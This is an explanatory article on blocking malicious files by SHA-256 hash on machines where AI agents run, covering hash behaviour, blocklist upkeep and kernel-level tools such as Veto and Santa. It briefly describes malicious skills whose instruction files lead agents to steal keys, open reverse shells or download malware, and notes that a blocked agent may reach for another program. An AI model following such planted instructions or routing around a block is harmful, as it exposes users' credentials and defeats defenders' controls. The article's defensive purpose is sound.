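# Blocking known malicious files by SHA-256 hash on systems that run AI agents

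## What a file hash identifies

A hash blocklist is a list of short fingerprints, each computed from a file that someone has already judged malicious or unwanted. Before a file runs, installs or loads, security software computes its fingerprint in the same way and blocks it if the fingerprint is on the list. Antivirus products have worked partly in this way for decades. Today the fingerprints are usually computed with SHA-256, a hash function that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2001.

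Hash blocklists were originally developed for executable files such as programs, installers and libraries. AI agents have widened their use, because agents run programs and also follow instructions in plain text files. By following those instructions, an agent can do damage that used to require a malicious program, so it makes sense to hash the text files too.

### Agents, skills and registries

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or calling network services. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are programming agents. The user types a request, and a language model chooses an action, then reads the result before choosing the next one. The agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it. Unless its access has been restricted, any program it launches can access whatever that person's own programs can, including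 saved keys and passwords.

An instruction file is a text file that an agent reads and follows. Developers put an AGENTS.md file in a code project to give agents standing directions, such as how to build the project and which folders to leave alone. A SKILL.md file explains how to do one kind of task. These files do nothing when opened in a text editor, but they work more like programs written in English when an agent reads them. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a risk catalogue from a software-security non-profit, cites a finding by the security company Snyk that three lines in a SKILL.md file were enough to steal SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to remote servers.

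A skill is an installable folder that gives an agent a new ability. It holds an instruction file and often scripts and data. A minimal calculator skill might have two files, SKILL.md and calculate.py, with the first reading:

```
---
name: math-calculator
description: Evaluates arithmetic expressions.
---
When the user asks for a calculation, run
calculate.py with the expression and report the result.
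```

The agent uses the description to decide when the skill is relevant, then reads the rest and runs the script. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports a real skill named math-calculator with an equally bland description. Line 32 of its calculate.py opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server through which the attacker can send commands.

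A registry is a public site from which people install skills or software packages. According to OWASP, publishing on ClawHub, a skill registry, once required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mostly index public GitHub repositories and do not vet what they index. The team confirmed that 157 skills, about one in 630, were malicious, and the registries removed them all after the team reported them. Removal from a registry does not by itself delete installed copies, but a hash list on the machine can still detect them.

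### From bytes to 256 bits

SHA-256 takes a sequence of bytes of practically any length and returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The function pads the input to fill a whole number of 512-bit blocks, then mixes each block in turn into a 256-bit internal state through 64 steps of additions, bit rotations and simple logic. The state after the last block is the hash. The function uses no key or randomness, so every computer gets the same hash for the same bytes.

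Programmers check their implementations against standard inputs with published answers. Here are four, with no line break after the text:

| Input | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| (nothing: an empty file) | e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855 |
| a | ca978112ca1bbdcafac231b39a23dc4da786eff8147c4e72b9807785afee48bb |
| c | 2e7d2c03a9507ae265ecf5b5356885a53393a2029d241394997265a1a25aefc6 |
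| abc | ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad |

The letters "a" and "c" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding. Their SHA-256 hashes match in three of the 64 hexadecimal digits, while two unrelated random values would match in four on average. Nobody can therefore tell from their hashes that two files are nearly the same.

A file's name, folder and modification date are normally not part of its contents, so renaming a listed file does not get it past the list. But changes to its contents that a person would never notice will get it past. For example, Git, the version-control program, can convert line endings when it copies a text file onto a Windows machine. A SKILL.md file converted this way has the same words but a different hash, and an agent would still follow it.

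### What a match establishes

To check a file, software computes its hash and looks for that value in a table. A file matches only if every byte is the same as in the listed file. If there is a match, the software applies the action specified in the entry. Otherwise, the file goes on to any other checks. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a billion of them fit in 32 gigabytes, not counting the reason, source and other details stored with each entry.

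A match therefore shows that someone has already judged these exact bytes malicious. How reliable that judgment is depends on who made it and how. If the hash is not on the list, the file may be harmless, new malware, or a listed file with one space added. A script can also download its harmful code when it runs, in which case the hash covers only the script that does the downloading.

Could an innocent file match by accident? As far as anyone can tell, SHA-256 outputs behave like random 256-bit numbers, so one clean file has a chance of 1 in 2^256 of hitting any given entry. Take a deployment far larger than any real one needs to be, with a billion entries and a trillion different files checked. That makes 10^9 × 10^12 = 10^21 pairs, and the chance of even one accidental match is at most about

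10^21 / 2^256 ≈ 10^21 / (1.16 × 10^77) ≈ 9 × 10^-57.

A memory fault in the machine doing the lookup is far more likely than an accidental match between two different files, provided the tool compares the whole hash. *Colliding Secure Hashes* (Buchanan, 2023) uses truncation, which discards some of the digits, to make a sound hash weak enough to attack. Truncation also makes accidental matches more common. If a tool compared only the first eight hexadecimal digits, a list of a billion hashes would block about one clean file in five.

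If a blocklist of full hashes stops a harmless file, the list almost certainly has a wrong entry. A study by Liu and colleagues suggests how easily wrong entries could arise. Their automated pattern scan flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious. They ran all of these in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, saw warning signs in 762, and confirmed the 157 after reviewing those 762 by hand. An operator who had listed everything the scan flagged would have blocked about 27 skills for each one the team could confirm. Some of the unconfirmed skills may have been malicious without showing it in a 60-second run, but ordinary configuration code also does some of the things the scan flags, such as accessing an API key.

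Clerical mistakes can also block harmless files. A malicious skill may contain an untouched copy of a popular open-source library, and someone who adds every file in the skill's folder to the blocklist blocks that library everywhere. A failed download can cause a worse mistake. If it leaves an empty file and the analyst lists that file's hash (e3b0c442…, in the first row of the table above), the entry matches every empty file on every machine, including the many in Python projects.

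### Blocklists, allowlists and pins

A blocklist allows everything that is not on it, while an allowlist specifies which files or publishers may run and the system blocks everything else. The same hash lookup can serve both. Microsoft's *Indicator of compromise (IoC) overview* describes how administrators of Defender for Endpoint, the company's security product for workplace machines, can enter a file hash and choose whether to block or allow it.

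A blocklist that isn't kept up to date misses new malware. An allowlist made of hashes needs a new entry for every update of every approved program, and missing entries stop legitimate work. Many allowlists avoid some of this upkeep by approving a publisher's digital signature. Similarly, Microsoft advises against using hashes to block whole applications, because an application typically consists of many files and each version has different hashes.

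Hash pinning is narrower than an allowlist. A pin ties one name to one expected hash, so an installer asked for version 1.2 of a skill accepts exactly one sequence of bytes. If the registry delivers anything else under that name, the installation fails, whether the maintainer fixed a typo or an attacker took over the maintainer's account. Unlike a blocklist, pinning can reject a new file before anyone has seen it or judged it bad. OWASP recommends pinning installed skills, raising an alert on any change to them, and pinning the packages they pull in. A pin is no evidence that the expected file was safe, and someone who pins a malicious skill will get that same skill with every install.

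A mistyped hash also affects pinning and blocklisting differently. OWASP's sample pins for two Python packages each have 67 hexadecimal digits, three more than a SHA-256 hash. An installer that enforced them would refuse both packages, and the developer would find the error within a minute. The same mistake in a blocklist creates an entry that can never match a file, and nobody notices unless they test it.

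### Collisions and second preimages

An attacker can also try to create files with matching hashes deliberately. In a collision attack, the attacker produces two different files with the same hash and is free to design both. In a second-preimage attack, one file already exists, such as a popular program, and the attacker has to find a different file with the same hash.

Finding a collision takes much less computation than finding a second preimage because the attacker can design both files. Each new trial file can match any earlier one, so for an ideal n-bit hash, brute force finds a collision after about 2^(n/2) trials. A second preimage must match the hash of one particular file, which takes about 2^n trials. For SHA-256, these figures are 2^128 and 2^256.

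Neither attack helps with the most obvious aim, which is to get a listed file past a blocklist. For that the attacker needs a different hash, and changing any byte provides one for free. The attacks do make other things possible:

| Attack | Against a blocklist | Against an allowlist or pin |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The attacker makes a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, waits until people depend on the harmless one, then reports the malicious one. The list blocks both. | The attacker submits the harmless file for approval and later delivers the malicious one in its place. |
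| Second preimage | The attacker makes a malicious file with the hash of somebody else's program and reports it. The list blocks that program. | The attacker makes a malicious file with the hash of a program that is already approved. It runs without any new review. |

When a harmless file and a malicious file share a hash, a blocklist's usual harm is stopping legitimate work, while an allowlist's is letting hostile code run. An "allow" entry in a blocklist product carries the allowlist's risk, because an analyst who clears the harmless file also clears the malicious one.

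Two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, were retired because people could deliberately create collisions. Both have structural weaknesses that, as Buchanan notes, people can use to engineer collisions with much less computation than the designers intended. Accidental collisions were not the problem. Even with MD5's 128-bit hashes, the chance of an accidental match in the oversized deployment above would be only about 3 × 10^-18.

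NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 in 2006 and again in 2015, but many companies kept using it, partly because nobody had produced an actual collision. In 2017, Stevens's *First Collision for Full SHA 1* presented the first one, built so that an attacker could make two distinct PDF files with the same hash. In January 2020, CoinDesk's *Your PGP Key?* reported that the cryptographers Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had forged a key in another person's name, which Peyrin said cost about $45,000 in rented computing. They used a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts from two different beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. This method suits file forgery well because the beginnings can be almost anything.

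Git still uses SHA-1, protected by code that recognises the traces of a manufactured collision. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, measured an existing library for this at 29% of plain SHA-1's speed before writing a faster one. A new hash list has no existing MD5 or SHA-1 hashes to support, so there is no good reason to start it with either function. Old MD5 entries in a blocklist will still catch exact copies of the files they came from, but MD5 pins need replacing.

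Cryptographers measure progress against SHA-256 by attacking versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. The record for collisions had stood at 31 steps since 2013, until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37 with a theoretical attack. For collisions that can be computed in practice, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the record from 31 steps to 35. In June 2026, a preprint by an overlapping team, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reduced the complexity of a 36-step attack to 2^58.1, which is within practical reach, and described the first 38-step attack, with a complexity of 2^104.3. The 39 steps in the title refer to the related function SHA-512; the method failed on 39-step SHA-256.

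The 38-step attack takes about 14 million times less computation than brute force, but a machine trying 10^18 candidates a second would still need some 800,000 years to complete it, and the attack doesn't cover the function's other 26 steps. Preimage attacks, which look for a file that matches a given hash, cover more steps. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended them from 45 steps to 47, also only in theory. None of these papers reports an attack on the full function.

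Some designers would still like a wider security margin than SHA-256 offers. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reported that in November 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, chose a different hash, Keccak-256, for the network's planned defences against quantum computers. HeadTopics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security* gives the comparison behind the choice: the best collision attacks reach 38 of 64 rounds of SHA-256 and 5 of 24 rounds of Keccak-256. A blocklist depends much less on collision resistance than a blockchain does, and nothing in this year's results is a reason to move one off SHA-256. If operators ever had to switch, they could not convert the old entries, because a new hash has to be computed from the original bytes. They would need to have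 kept the malicious files or find someone who had.

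## Adding, distributing and withdrawing entries

An analyst adding an entry to a hash blocklist has to work out exactly which file to hash, check that blocking it won't stop legitimate work, and distribute the entry to every machine. Later, someone has to decide whether to keep the entry, and remove it quickly if it was a mistake.

### Where hashes come from

The best evidence for an entry is a file recovered from the organisation's own machines. The analyst can compute the hash directly from the file and usually has some record of what the program did. One incident may still need several entries. A single hash covers every infected machine only if the attacker used the same program throughout, as Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) point out in the Internet Engineering Task Force guide *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*. If the attacker varied the program,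 the analyst has to find the other versions too.

Security researchers often publish hashes from attacks they have investigated. In February 2026, the security company Rapid7 analysed an attack involving Notepad++, a Windows text editor. A malicious installer called update.exe had run shortly after the editor and its updater. Rapid7 unpacked the installer and published a SHA-256 hash and a short description for each file inside. Other organisations could copy those hashes within minutes, but they were relying on Rapid7's analysis. They also needed to read the descriptions, because attackers pack harmless files alongside malicious ones.

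VirusTotal checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines and reports which ones flag them. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user, hightower6eu, and judged all of them malicious. One of them, "Yahoo Finance", contained instructions for Windows users to download a password-protected ZIP file and run the program inside, openclaw-agent.exe. The instructions for Mac users led to a different program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

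No antivirus engine flagged the skill package itself, which contained almost no code. Several flagged openclaw-agent.exe, and 16 flagged the Mac program. A clean result from the engines is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to analyze the whole skill, did flag the package, but its warnings need checking before anyone turns them into entries, because it also marks skills as dangerous for careless programming, such as passwords left in the code. VirusTotal published separate SHA-256 hashes for the package and the two programs. An operator would want all three, because the package's hash won't match the programs people download by following its instructions.

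Public databases of malicious packages mostly identify a package by its name and version. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs *Malicious Packages*, which collects reports on packages from npm (the main JavaScript registry), PyPI (its Python counterpart) and other registries. People can search it through OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how to search by package name and registry, with or without a version. Cloudsmith's *Risk detection* describes a package-hosting service that matches packages to advisories in the same way.

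Matching by name can flag a harmless package as malicious. Douglas, for example, tested a scanner on a harmless package he had written and named "reuests", after a known malicious imitation of the Python library requests. A hash search can distinguish his package from the malware, but a name search can cover every version of a package, including versions that nobody has hashed.

A record of a malicious package may contain few usable hashes. OSV's *Malicious code in openai-agents-helpers (npm)* (2026) lists 25 versions of a package but gives SHA-256 hashes for only two files. The package posed as a helper for OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, and on installation it sent account names, cloud settings and other details from the developer's computer to an outside server. One of the two files is package.json, which normally contains the version number and so changes with every release. The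 other is scripts/postinstall.js, the script that collected the data, and its hash will match any version that includes it unchanged. The record gives hashes of the complete archive only for version 1.3.2, and only in SHA-1 and SHA-512. An operator who wants the SHA-256 hash has to find a copy of the archive and compute it.

The same record contains 26 other values labelled "sha256", which appear to identify the reports that the database received rather than any file in the package. In OSV's *Malicious code in sha256-validation (npm)* (2025), one such value covers 22 versions, which the hash of a package archive could not do. An automatic importer that copied every field labelled "sha256" would give the blocklist entries that never match a file.

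Douglas says that OSV classifies most malicious packages within three days, but naming the individual versions can take longer. The first report on openai-agents-helpers, dated 29 June 2026, named only version 1.3.2, and reports naming 23 of the other versions arrived on 9 July. But the first report marked every version as affected, so a search by package name could have caught the others from the start.

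Two databases that list the same package may both be relying on one finding. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains how the company imports OpenSSF's reports into its own database. More than half of the new npm reports each month originally came from GitHub.

### What an entry records

Microsoft calls an entry in Defender for Endpoint an indicator. Each one must have a value, a type, an action, a title and a description. The expiry date, severity, recommended response and groups of machines are optional. The submission form has no field for the source or for the person who approved the entry, so operators have to record these in the description or elsewhere.

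They will need that information later. Paine and colleagues argue that defenders can't make much use of an indicator without context, such as its role in an attack and when somebody last saw it. A help-desk worker facing a blocked program needs to know why someone listed it, and an analyst who hears that a source has retracted a report needs to find every entry that came from it. Here is an illustrative entry for one of the files above:

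| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | 17703b3d5e8e1fe69d6a6c78a240d8c84b32465fe62bed5610fb29335fe42283 |
| File | openclaw-agent.exe, a Windows program |
| Action | Block and remediate |
| Reason | A malicious skill tells users to run it; several antivirus engines detect a trojan |
| Source | VirusTotal, 2 February 2026 |
| Related entries | The skill package and the Mac program |
| Scope | All Windows machines |
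| Added by, approved by | Two named people, 3 February 2026 |
| Expiry date | 3 August 2026, after a review |

If the hash came from another organisation, the entry should also record who else may see it. Many groups mark this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from TLP:CLEAR, which allows sharing with anyone, to TLP:RED, which allows no further sharing.

### Checks before an entry goes live

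The simplest check is that the value has 64 hexadecimal digits. This catches a missing digit but not a wrong one, so it's better to recompute the hash from the file whenever someone has a copy. Paine and colleagues say that copying errors are common during busy incidents, but they also happen at other times. Douglas's sample query about axios, a JavaScript library that attackers compromised, searches for version 1.4.1, but he later gives the compromised version as 1.14.1. GitHub's importer rejects any record that fails its format checks instead of trying to repair it.

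A correctly copied hash can still block harmless files, as the hash of the empty file does. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, maintains warning lists to catch such entries, including hashes of empty files, known harmless files, and files that often appear in threat reports by mistake. The damage from an empty-file entry depends on the tool. On Windows, Defender applies file indicators only to .exe and .dll files, so it would not block the empty files in a Python project. A tool that hashes everything in a skill's folder could reject every skill that contains an empty file.

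The Notepad++ attack is a harder case. According to Hive Pro's *Chrysalis Backdoor*, one file in the installer, BluetoothService.exe, has the same hash as the Bitdefender Submission Wizard, a legitimate program from an antivirus company. The attackers used DLL sideloading. Windows programs load shared code from files called DLLs, and some programs will load any file with the right name from their own folder. The attackers put the genuine Bitdefender program in a folder with a malicious log.dll, which the program then loaded.

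An entry for BluetoothService.exe would stop this attack, but it would also block legitimate use of the same Bitdefender program. Listing the malicious log.dll instead avoids that problem. Hive Pro recommends searching for copies of the Bitdefender program in unusual folders, since the location can reveal an attack even though the hash is the same as in legitimate use.

Common libraries cause the same difficulty. Velociraptor, a tool for searching many computers for evidence of an attack, has search rules for the Notepad++ incident. One covers libtcc.dll, a library from the publicly available Tiny C Compiler. If the attackers used an unmodified copy, an entry for its hash would block every program that relies on the same build. The Velociraptor rule instead looks for the file in a particular folder where it doesn't belong.

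Whether such an entry is acceptable depends on who uses it. Paine and colleagues give the example of a remote administration tool, which is suspicious in a company that never uses it but ordinary in one that does. A company with no Bitdefender software might reasonably list BluetoothService.exe for a week while it searches its machines, but a public blocklist should leave it out.

Before blocking a file, an operator can search the organisation's own records to see how common it is. Mertens (2017), in *IOC's*, includes DLL hashes among the "classic bad" indicators that cause false alarms. He recommends testing shared network rules on traffic recorded at a busy time, such as first thing in the morning, and the same approach works for hashes. If supposedly rare malware turns up on 300 machines, either the incident is very large or the entry is wrong, and someone should find out which before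 enforcing it. Microsoft's Files API lookup service classifies a hash as malicious, suspicious, clean or unknown. A "clean" result is a good reason to stop and investigate, but an "unknown" result doesn't show whether the entry is right, because new malware is usually unknown.

*Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a setup guide from Expel, which handles security for other firms, describes an automated procedure that includes some of these checks. Expel's software checks whether the hash is already listed in Defender, then adds the entry. Customers can mark particular hashes "Never block", and if Expel's analysts want to block one of these, the customer decides.

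Requiring more human review slows the publication of new entries. OpenSSF's *How to contribute* requires a review of every submission. GitHub publishes the malware reports it imports without anyone reading them first, because a package may be stealing passwords while its report waits in a queue. To limit the damage from bad data, GitHub caps the number of advisories that one import can create. If an import exceeds the cap, the system publishes none of them and alerts the staff. GitHub's advisories produce alerts, so a false one mostly wastes developers' time. But an automatic block on the wrong library could stop a company's work, which justifies slower and stricter checks.

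### Getting entries onto machines

Defender allows each tenant (one organisation's account) 15,000 active indicators, and Microsoft does not grant increases. Blocked web addresses, IP addresses and certificates also count as indicators. The limit is a product restriction rather than a storage one, since 15,000 hashes would take up less than half a megabyte. It rules out copying large public collections such as AlienVault, in which Paine and colleagues counted 5,452,442 SHA-256 hashes in January 2023. Defender could hold fewer than 0.3% of them. Operators can save space by leaving out hashes of files that Defender already detects.

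An operator can submit up to 100 requests a minute but only 1,500 an hour, so adding 15,000 indicators one at a time would take ten hours. Bulk import is faster. Microsoft's *Import Indicators API* returns a separate result for each indicator, and a script should check them all because one can fail while the rest succeed.

A security product can accept an entry well before enforcing it. Microsoft says that Defender typically starts enforcing a file block within 15 minutes, but that the average is 30 minutes and it can take more than two hours. The gap between the typical and average times suggests that a minority of slow updates account for much of the delay. Microsoft's *Manage indicators*, an older training text, gives a couple of minutes, or 30 minutes or more in some cases, but planning around the shorter figures would be unwise. An agent can download and run a program in seconds, so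 a machine that is already under attack needs disconnecting from the network at once.

Some entries never take effect. Defender does not apply indicators on machines where its antivirus is in passive mode, usually because another antivirus product is the primary one. A block for a SKILL.md file does nothing on any platform, because Defender's file indicators cover only programs and certain kinds of script. A simple test is to compile a harmless program, add its hash to the list, and try to run it on each type of machine.

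Blocking by hash works poorly for applications that change often. Suppose a company wants to ban a programming agent with 40 program files and weekly updates. If every file changes with each update, the company needs 40 × 52 = 2,080 new hashes a year, and seven such applications would almost fill Defender's list in a year. Each new version would also run freely until someone had obtained and hashed it and the block had spread.

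Microsoft therefore recommends blocking applications with Windows Defender Application Control or AppLocker instead of by hash. These Windows features can decide what may run using broader rules, such as who signed a program. Microsoft does accept a hash block as an immediate stopgap for a newly identified file. This suits malware well, because a particular malicious file keeps the same hash even if the attacker later makes other files.

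### Searching past records and cleaning up

A file may already have run somewhere before its hash reaches the list. Defender's cloud service regularly compares the data it has collected with the organisation's indicators, and analysts can also search the records. Microsoft's sample search covers 30 days and looks for the name that Defender gives to custom blocks, so it finds only attempts that Defender stopped after the entry took effect. Analysts have to search for the hash itself to find earlier activity.

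Paine and colleagues suggest checking other records, such as the hashes of old email attachments. These searches can miss files because the organisation may have deleted older records, the attacker may have altered them, or the software may never have computed a hash for that kind of file. The last problem is likely with instruction files, in which case someone has to scan the machines' current contents. For packages, an analyst can search projects' lockfiles, which list the exact versions installed. GitHub's Dependabot, which warns developers about dangerous packages, checks a project's existing packages against old advisories as soon as somebody turns on its malware alerts.

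The next step depends on whether the file ran. If someone downloaded a malicious program but never opened it, deleting it may be enough, but installing a package can run its code immediately. The advice OSV carries for openai-agents-helpers is to treat any computer that installed it as fully compromised and to replace all passwords and keys from a different computer. Removing the package may not remove everything the attacker installed, according to the same advice. For an agent, the credentials to replace include any it could use for online services.

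If a skill contains instructions to download the malicious file, the team also has to remove those instructions. If it deletes openclaw-agent.exe but leaves the skill in place, the agent or its user can still follow the instructions and download the program again. The blocklist won't stop the new download if its hash is different. Copies can also come back from backups, shared project folders and saved machine images, so it makes sense to keep the blocklist entry after the clean-up.

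### When entries expire

Security teams disagree about whether indicators should expire. Paine and colleagues recommend removing them at the end of their useful life to reduce false alarms. Dragos' *End of Life of an Indicator of Compromise (IOC)* says an indicator doesn't necessarily have an end of life, and what to do about an old one depends on the situation.

Specifying the type of indicator resolves much of the disagreement. An IP address that belonged to an attacker last year may belong to an innocent business today. A SHA-256 hash continues to identify the same bytes, so a correct entry for a malicious program does not become wrong with age. Old entries may stop matching anything as attackers switch to new files, but the only harm they do is take up some of the 15,000 places.

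An expiry date is still useful as a prompt to review an entry. A temporary block on a legitimate program needs a short one, perhaps a week. Confirmed malware can have a long one, or none if the list has plenty of room. When space runs short, the operator should first remove entries for files that attackers replace quickly. Paine and colleagues expect a document attached to a phishing email to change sooner than the tools an attacker uses after breaking in. The operator should keep a record of expired entries outside the product so that later searches can still use the hashes.

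### Reversing a mistaken block

The direct way to undo a mistaken block is to delete the entry. Expel's procedure is to find every indicator with that hash and delete each one. Microsoft gives the same waiting times for removing a block as for starting one, so some machines may keep blocking the file for two hours or more. Adding an "allow" indicator is less reliable because, if a file has both allow and block indicators, Defender normally applies the block first, although an indicator for a specific group of machines can take priority over one that covers them all.

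Deleting the entry does not restore files that Defender has already quarantined. Administrators can restore them by running a command on each affected machine. The command restores every file that custom blocks quarantined there in the previous 30 days, which may include real malware, so the entries for that malware need to be in force before anyone runs the command.

Mistakes in public databases take more work to undo, because other people have already copied them. If a whole OpenSSF report is wrong, the maintainers move it to a folder for withdrawn reports. If only some versions of a package were harmless, they keep the report and note which versions. GitHub's importer has to handle reports that are published and then removed within days. Anyone who copies reports into a blocklist has to process the withdrawals too. The same applies to registries' verdicts, which can change after publication.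 ClawHub, for example, rescans its skills daily.

GitHub records which version of OpenSSF's data each advisory came from and can remove an entire batch at once. A blocklist operator can do much the same by giving every import a batch number. After a block is reversed, the hash should go on the "Never block" list, or the next import may add it to the blocklist again.

### An illustrative incident

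The following timeline is invented. A company has 2,000 Windows machines, all running Defender. A skill tells agents to download an archive containing a malicious program, sync-helper.exe, and an ordinary copy of a common library. The entries take about 30 minutes on average to reach each machine, in line with Microsoft's figure.

| Time | Event | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | An alert shows that an agent has started sync-helper.exe, which is reading saved passwords. The security team disconnects the machine. | 1 known to be affected |
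| 09:40 | An analyst confirms that the program is malicious and computes the hashes of both files. | 1 known to be affected |
| 09:55 | A search of the past 30 days finds that the program first arrived six days ago. The team disconnects every machine that has it. | 14 have the program; it has run on 9 |
| 10:05 | The analyst adds block entries for both files without searching for the library. | 0 protected |
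| 10:20 | The entries have reached most machines. | 1,200 protected |
| 10:35 | On a machine without the entries, another agent follows the skill and runs the program. | 15 have had the program; it has run on 10 |
| 11:05 | More machines receive the entries. | 1,700 protected |
| 11:10 | Staff report that their accounting software won't start. It uses the library. | 60 can't run the software; 340 have the library |
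| 11:20 | The analyst deletes the library's entry and keeps the one for sync-helper.exe. | 60 still need repair |
| 12:10 | The entry for sync-helper.exe reaches the last machine. | 2,000 protected |
| 13:20 | The last machine stops blocking the library, and the team restores the quarantined copies. | 60 repaired |
| Tuesday | The team removes the skill everywhere, rebuilds the machines where the program ran and replaces their users' passwords and keys. It deletes the unused copies from the others. | 10 rebuilt; 5 cleaned |
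| Six months later | The entry comes up for review. An old backup triggered it last month, so the team renews it. | 1 attempt blocked |

The analyst could have avoided the accounting problem with one more search at 09:55, which would have found the library on 340 machines. Preventing the infection at 10:35 would have taken a different measure, because the hash had been on the list for half an hour but hadn't reached that machine. Blocking the download address at the company's firewall at 10:05 could have protected every machine behind it without waiting for Defender to update each one.

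## Blocking executables on machines where agents work

Once an entry reaches a machine, software there has to compare it with each program about to run. Much of this checking happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts programs and controls access to files. A check there applies whether a person or an agent launches the program.

### From request to refusal

Suppose an agent on a Linux machine has downloaded a malicious program called sync-helper, and the program's hash is on the machine's blocklist. The agent then tries to run it:

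1. The language model writes the command `./sync-helper --setup`. The agent passes it to a shell, a program that carries out text commands.
2. The shell creates a new process and calls execve, the Linux function that loads a program into a process.
3. The kernel finds the file at that path and opens it.
4. Before any of the program's instructions run, the kernel calls the security software. This computes the SHA-256 hash of the open file and looks for it in the blocklist.
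5. The hash is there, so execve fails with the error code EPERM and sync-helper never starts. If the hash weren't on the list, the kernel would go on to load the program.
6. The shell prints "Operation not permitted", and the agent reads this as the result of its command.

The check works the same way regardless of how the agent words its request or why it makes it, whether because of a user's instruction, a malicious skill or the model's own mistake.

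When a program is blocked, the agent reads the error message and may choose a different program to do the same job. The security team therefore needs a record of what happened. *Veto* describes such records for a blocking tool from Ona, a company that provides online workspaces for programming agents. Each record includes the program's hash and path, the command line, the time, and the process that launched the program, which helps an analyst work out which agent was responsible.

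### Names, paths and contents

Renaming or copying a program doesn't change its hash, but it can defeat a rule based on the program's name or path. This table compares three rules against the copy of sync-helper in /home/dev:

| Change | Rule for the path /home/dev/sync-helper | Rule for the name sync-helper | Rule for the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the file to another folder | No match | Match | Match |
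| Someone renames the file | No match | No match | Match |
| Someone copies it to another folder under a new name | No match for the copy | No match for the copy | Match |
| A new version replaces it at the same path | Match | Match | No match |
| A harmless program replaces it at the same path | Match, wrongly | Match, wrongly | No match |

The hash rule also works for links, because the kernel checks the same contents whether the file is run through a hard link (a second name for the same file) or a symbolic link (a small file that points to another path). When a tool is updated, its hash changes, and only the name and path rules match the new version. This makes them useful for banning a tool that updates often.

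The security software must also hash the same file that the kernel then runs. If it opens a file by its path, approves it, and lets the kernel open the path again, a different file might be there by then, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Ona avoids this by hashing the file and deciding whether to block it from one kernel reference to the file, within a single execve call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) similarly advises programs that request a check themselves to pass the kernel a file descriptor, which refers to a file they have already opened, instead of a path.

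### Ona's executable deny list

Ona's tool, Veto, runs as a Linux Security Module, a component that the kernel calls before it allows certain actions. In *Veto*, Ona claims that a language model cannot bypass or disable the tool because it operates below the agent. That position does protect the tool from an agent that merely rewrites its commands, but the stronger claim is the vendor's own.

An administrator enters either a full path, such as /usr/bin/curl, or a bare name, such as npx. Veto finds the matching executables, computes their SHA-256 hashes, and uses those hashes to decide what may run. The first version accepted only paths, up to 50 of them, which caused problems with containers, isolated environments with their own files. *Veto finds the executables. You just name them* (Fontana, 2026) gives the example of npx, a tool that runs JavaScript packages and can download them first.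 An agent's main workspace might have npx at /usr/local/bin/npx, while a container inside the workspace has it at /usr/bin/npx. The two copies come from different builds, so their hashes differ and blocking the first does not block the second.

Given a bare name such as npx, Veto searches the workspace and every container inside it, then hashes each match. It also monitors for new copies, because agents often add them by installing packages or downloading containers. Ona says this monitoring is best-effort. Veto updates a hash when it detects a change to a file, but it may miss some changes until the next full refresh.

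Once Veto has the hash of a blocked program, it stops the program from launching and prevents other programs from reading, copying or changing the file. This matters with agents because they can edit files as easily as they can run them.

Hash matching can block more than the administrator intended if several commands share one file. On Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution common in containers, wget is normally a link to BusyBox, which also provides the shell and basic commands such as ls and cp. An administrator who blocked /usr/bin/wget to stop downloads would block the hash of BusyBox, and the container would probably become unusable. Ona recommends trying rules for shells in audit mode first. Ona also keeps a list of its own essential programs, identified by hash, that no rule can block.

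Veto allows a program to run if an internal fault prevents the kernel from computing its hash, because one fault could otherwise stop all work in the environment. A rule also has no effect if Veto can't find and hash the file it names, for example because the name is misspelled. Administrators should test each rule by trying to run the program. They also need to restart any running environment, because it keeps the policy it started with.

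Veto's rules accept only paths and names, so an administrator cannot enter a hash from a threat report. To block the openclaw-agent program that VirusTotal analysed, the administrator would have to enter its name, and Veto could hash it only after a copy had arrived on the machine. Veto is therefore better suited to banning known tools than to blocking malware from an imported list.

### Santa's Binary and CDHash rules

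Santa is an open-source program that controls which programs may run on a Mac. According to North Pole Security's *Santa*, its main parts are a system extension that monitors launches and a local database of rules that the extension consults. Organisations usually send rules to the database from a central server, but the checks happen on the Mac itself.

A Binary rule contains the SHA-256 hash of a whole file, the same kind of hash that threat reports publish, so an operator can copy one into a rule. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* explains that a blocking rule can also carry a message for the user and a link to more information. Santa can hide its notifications, but the company advises against doing this often because people waste time trying to work out why a program won't start.

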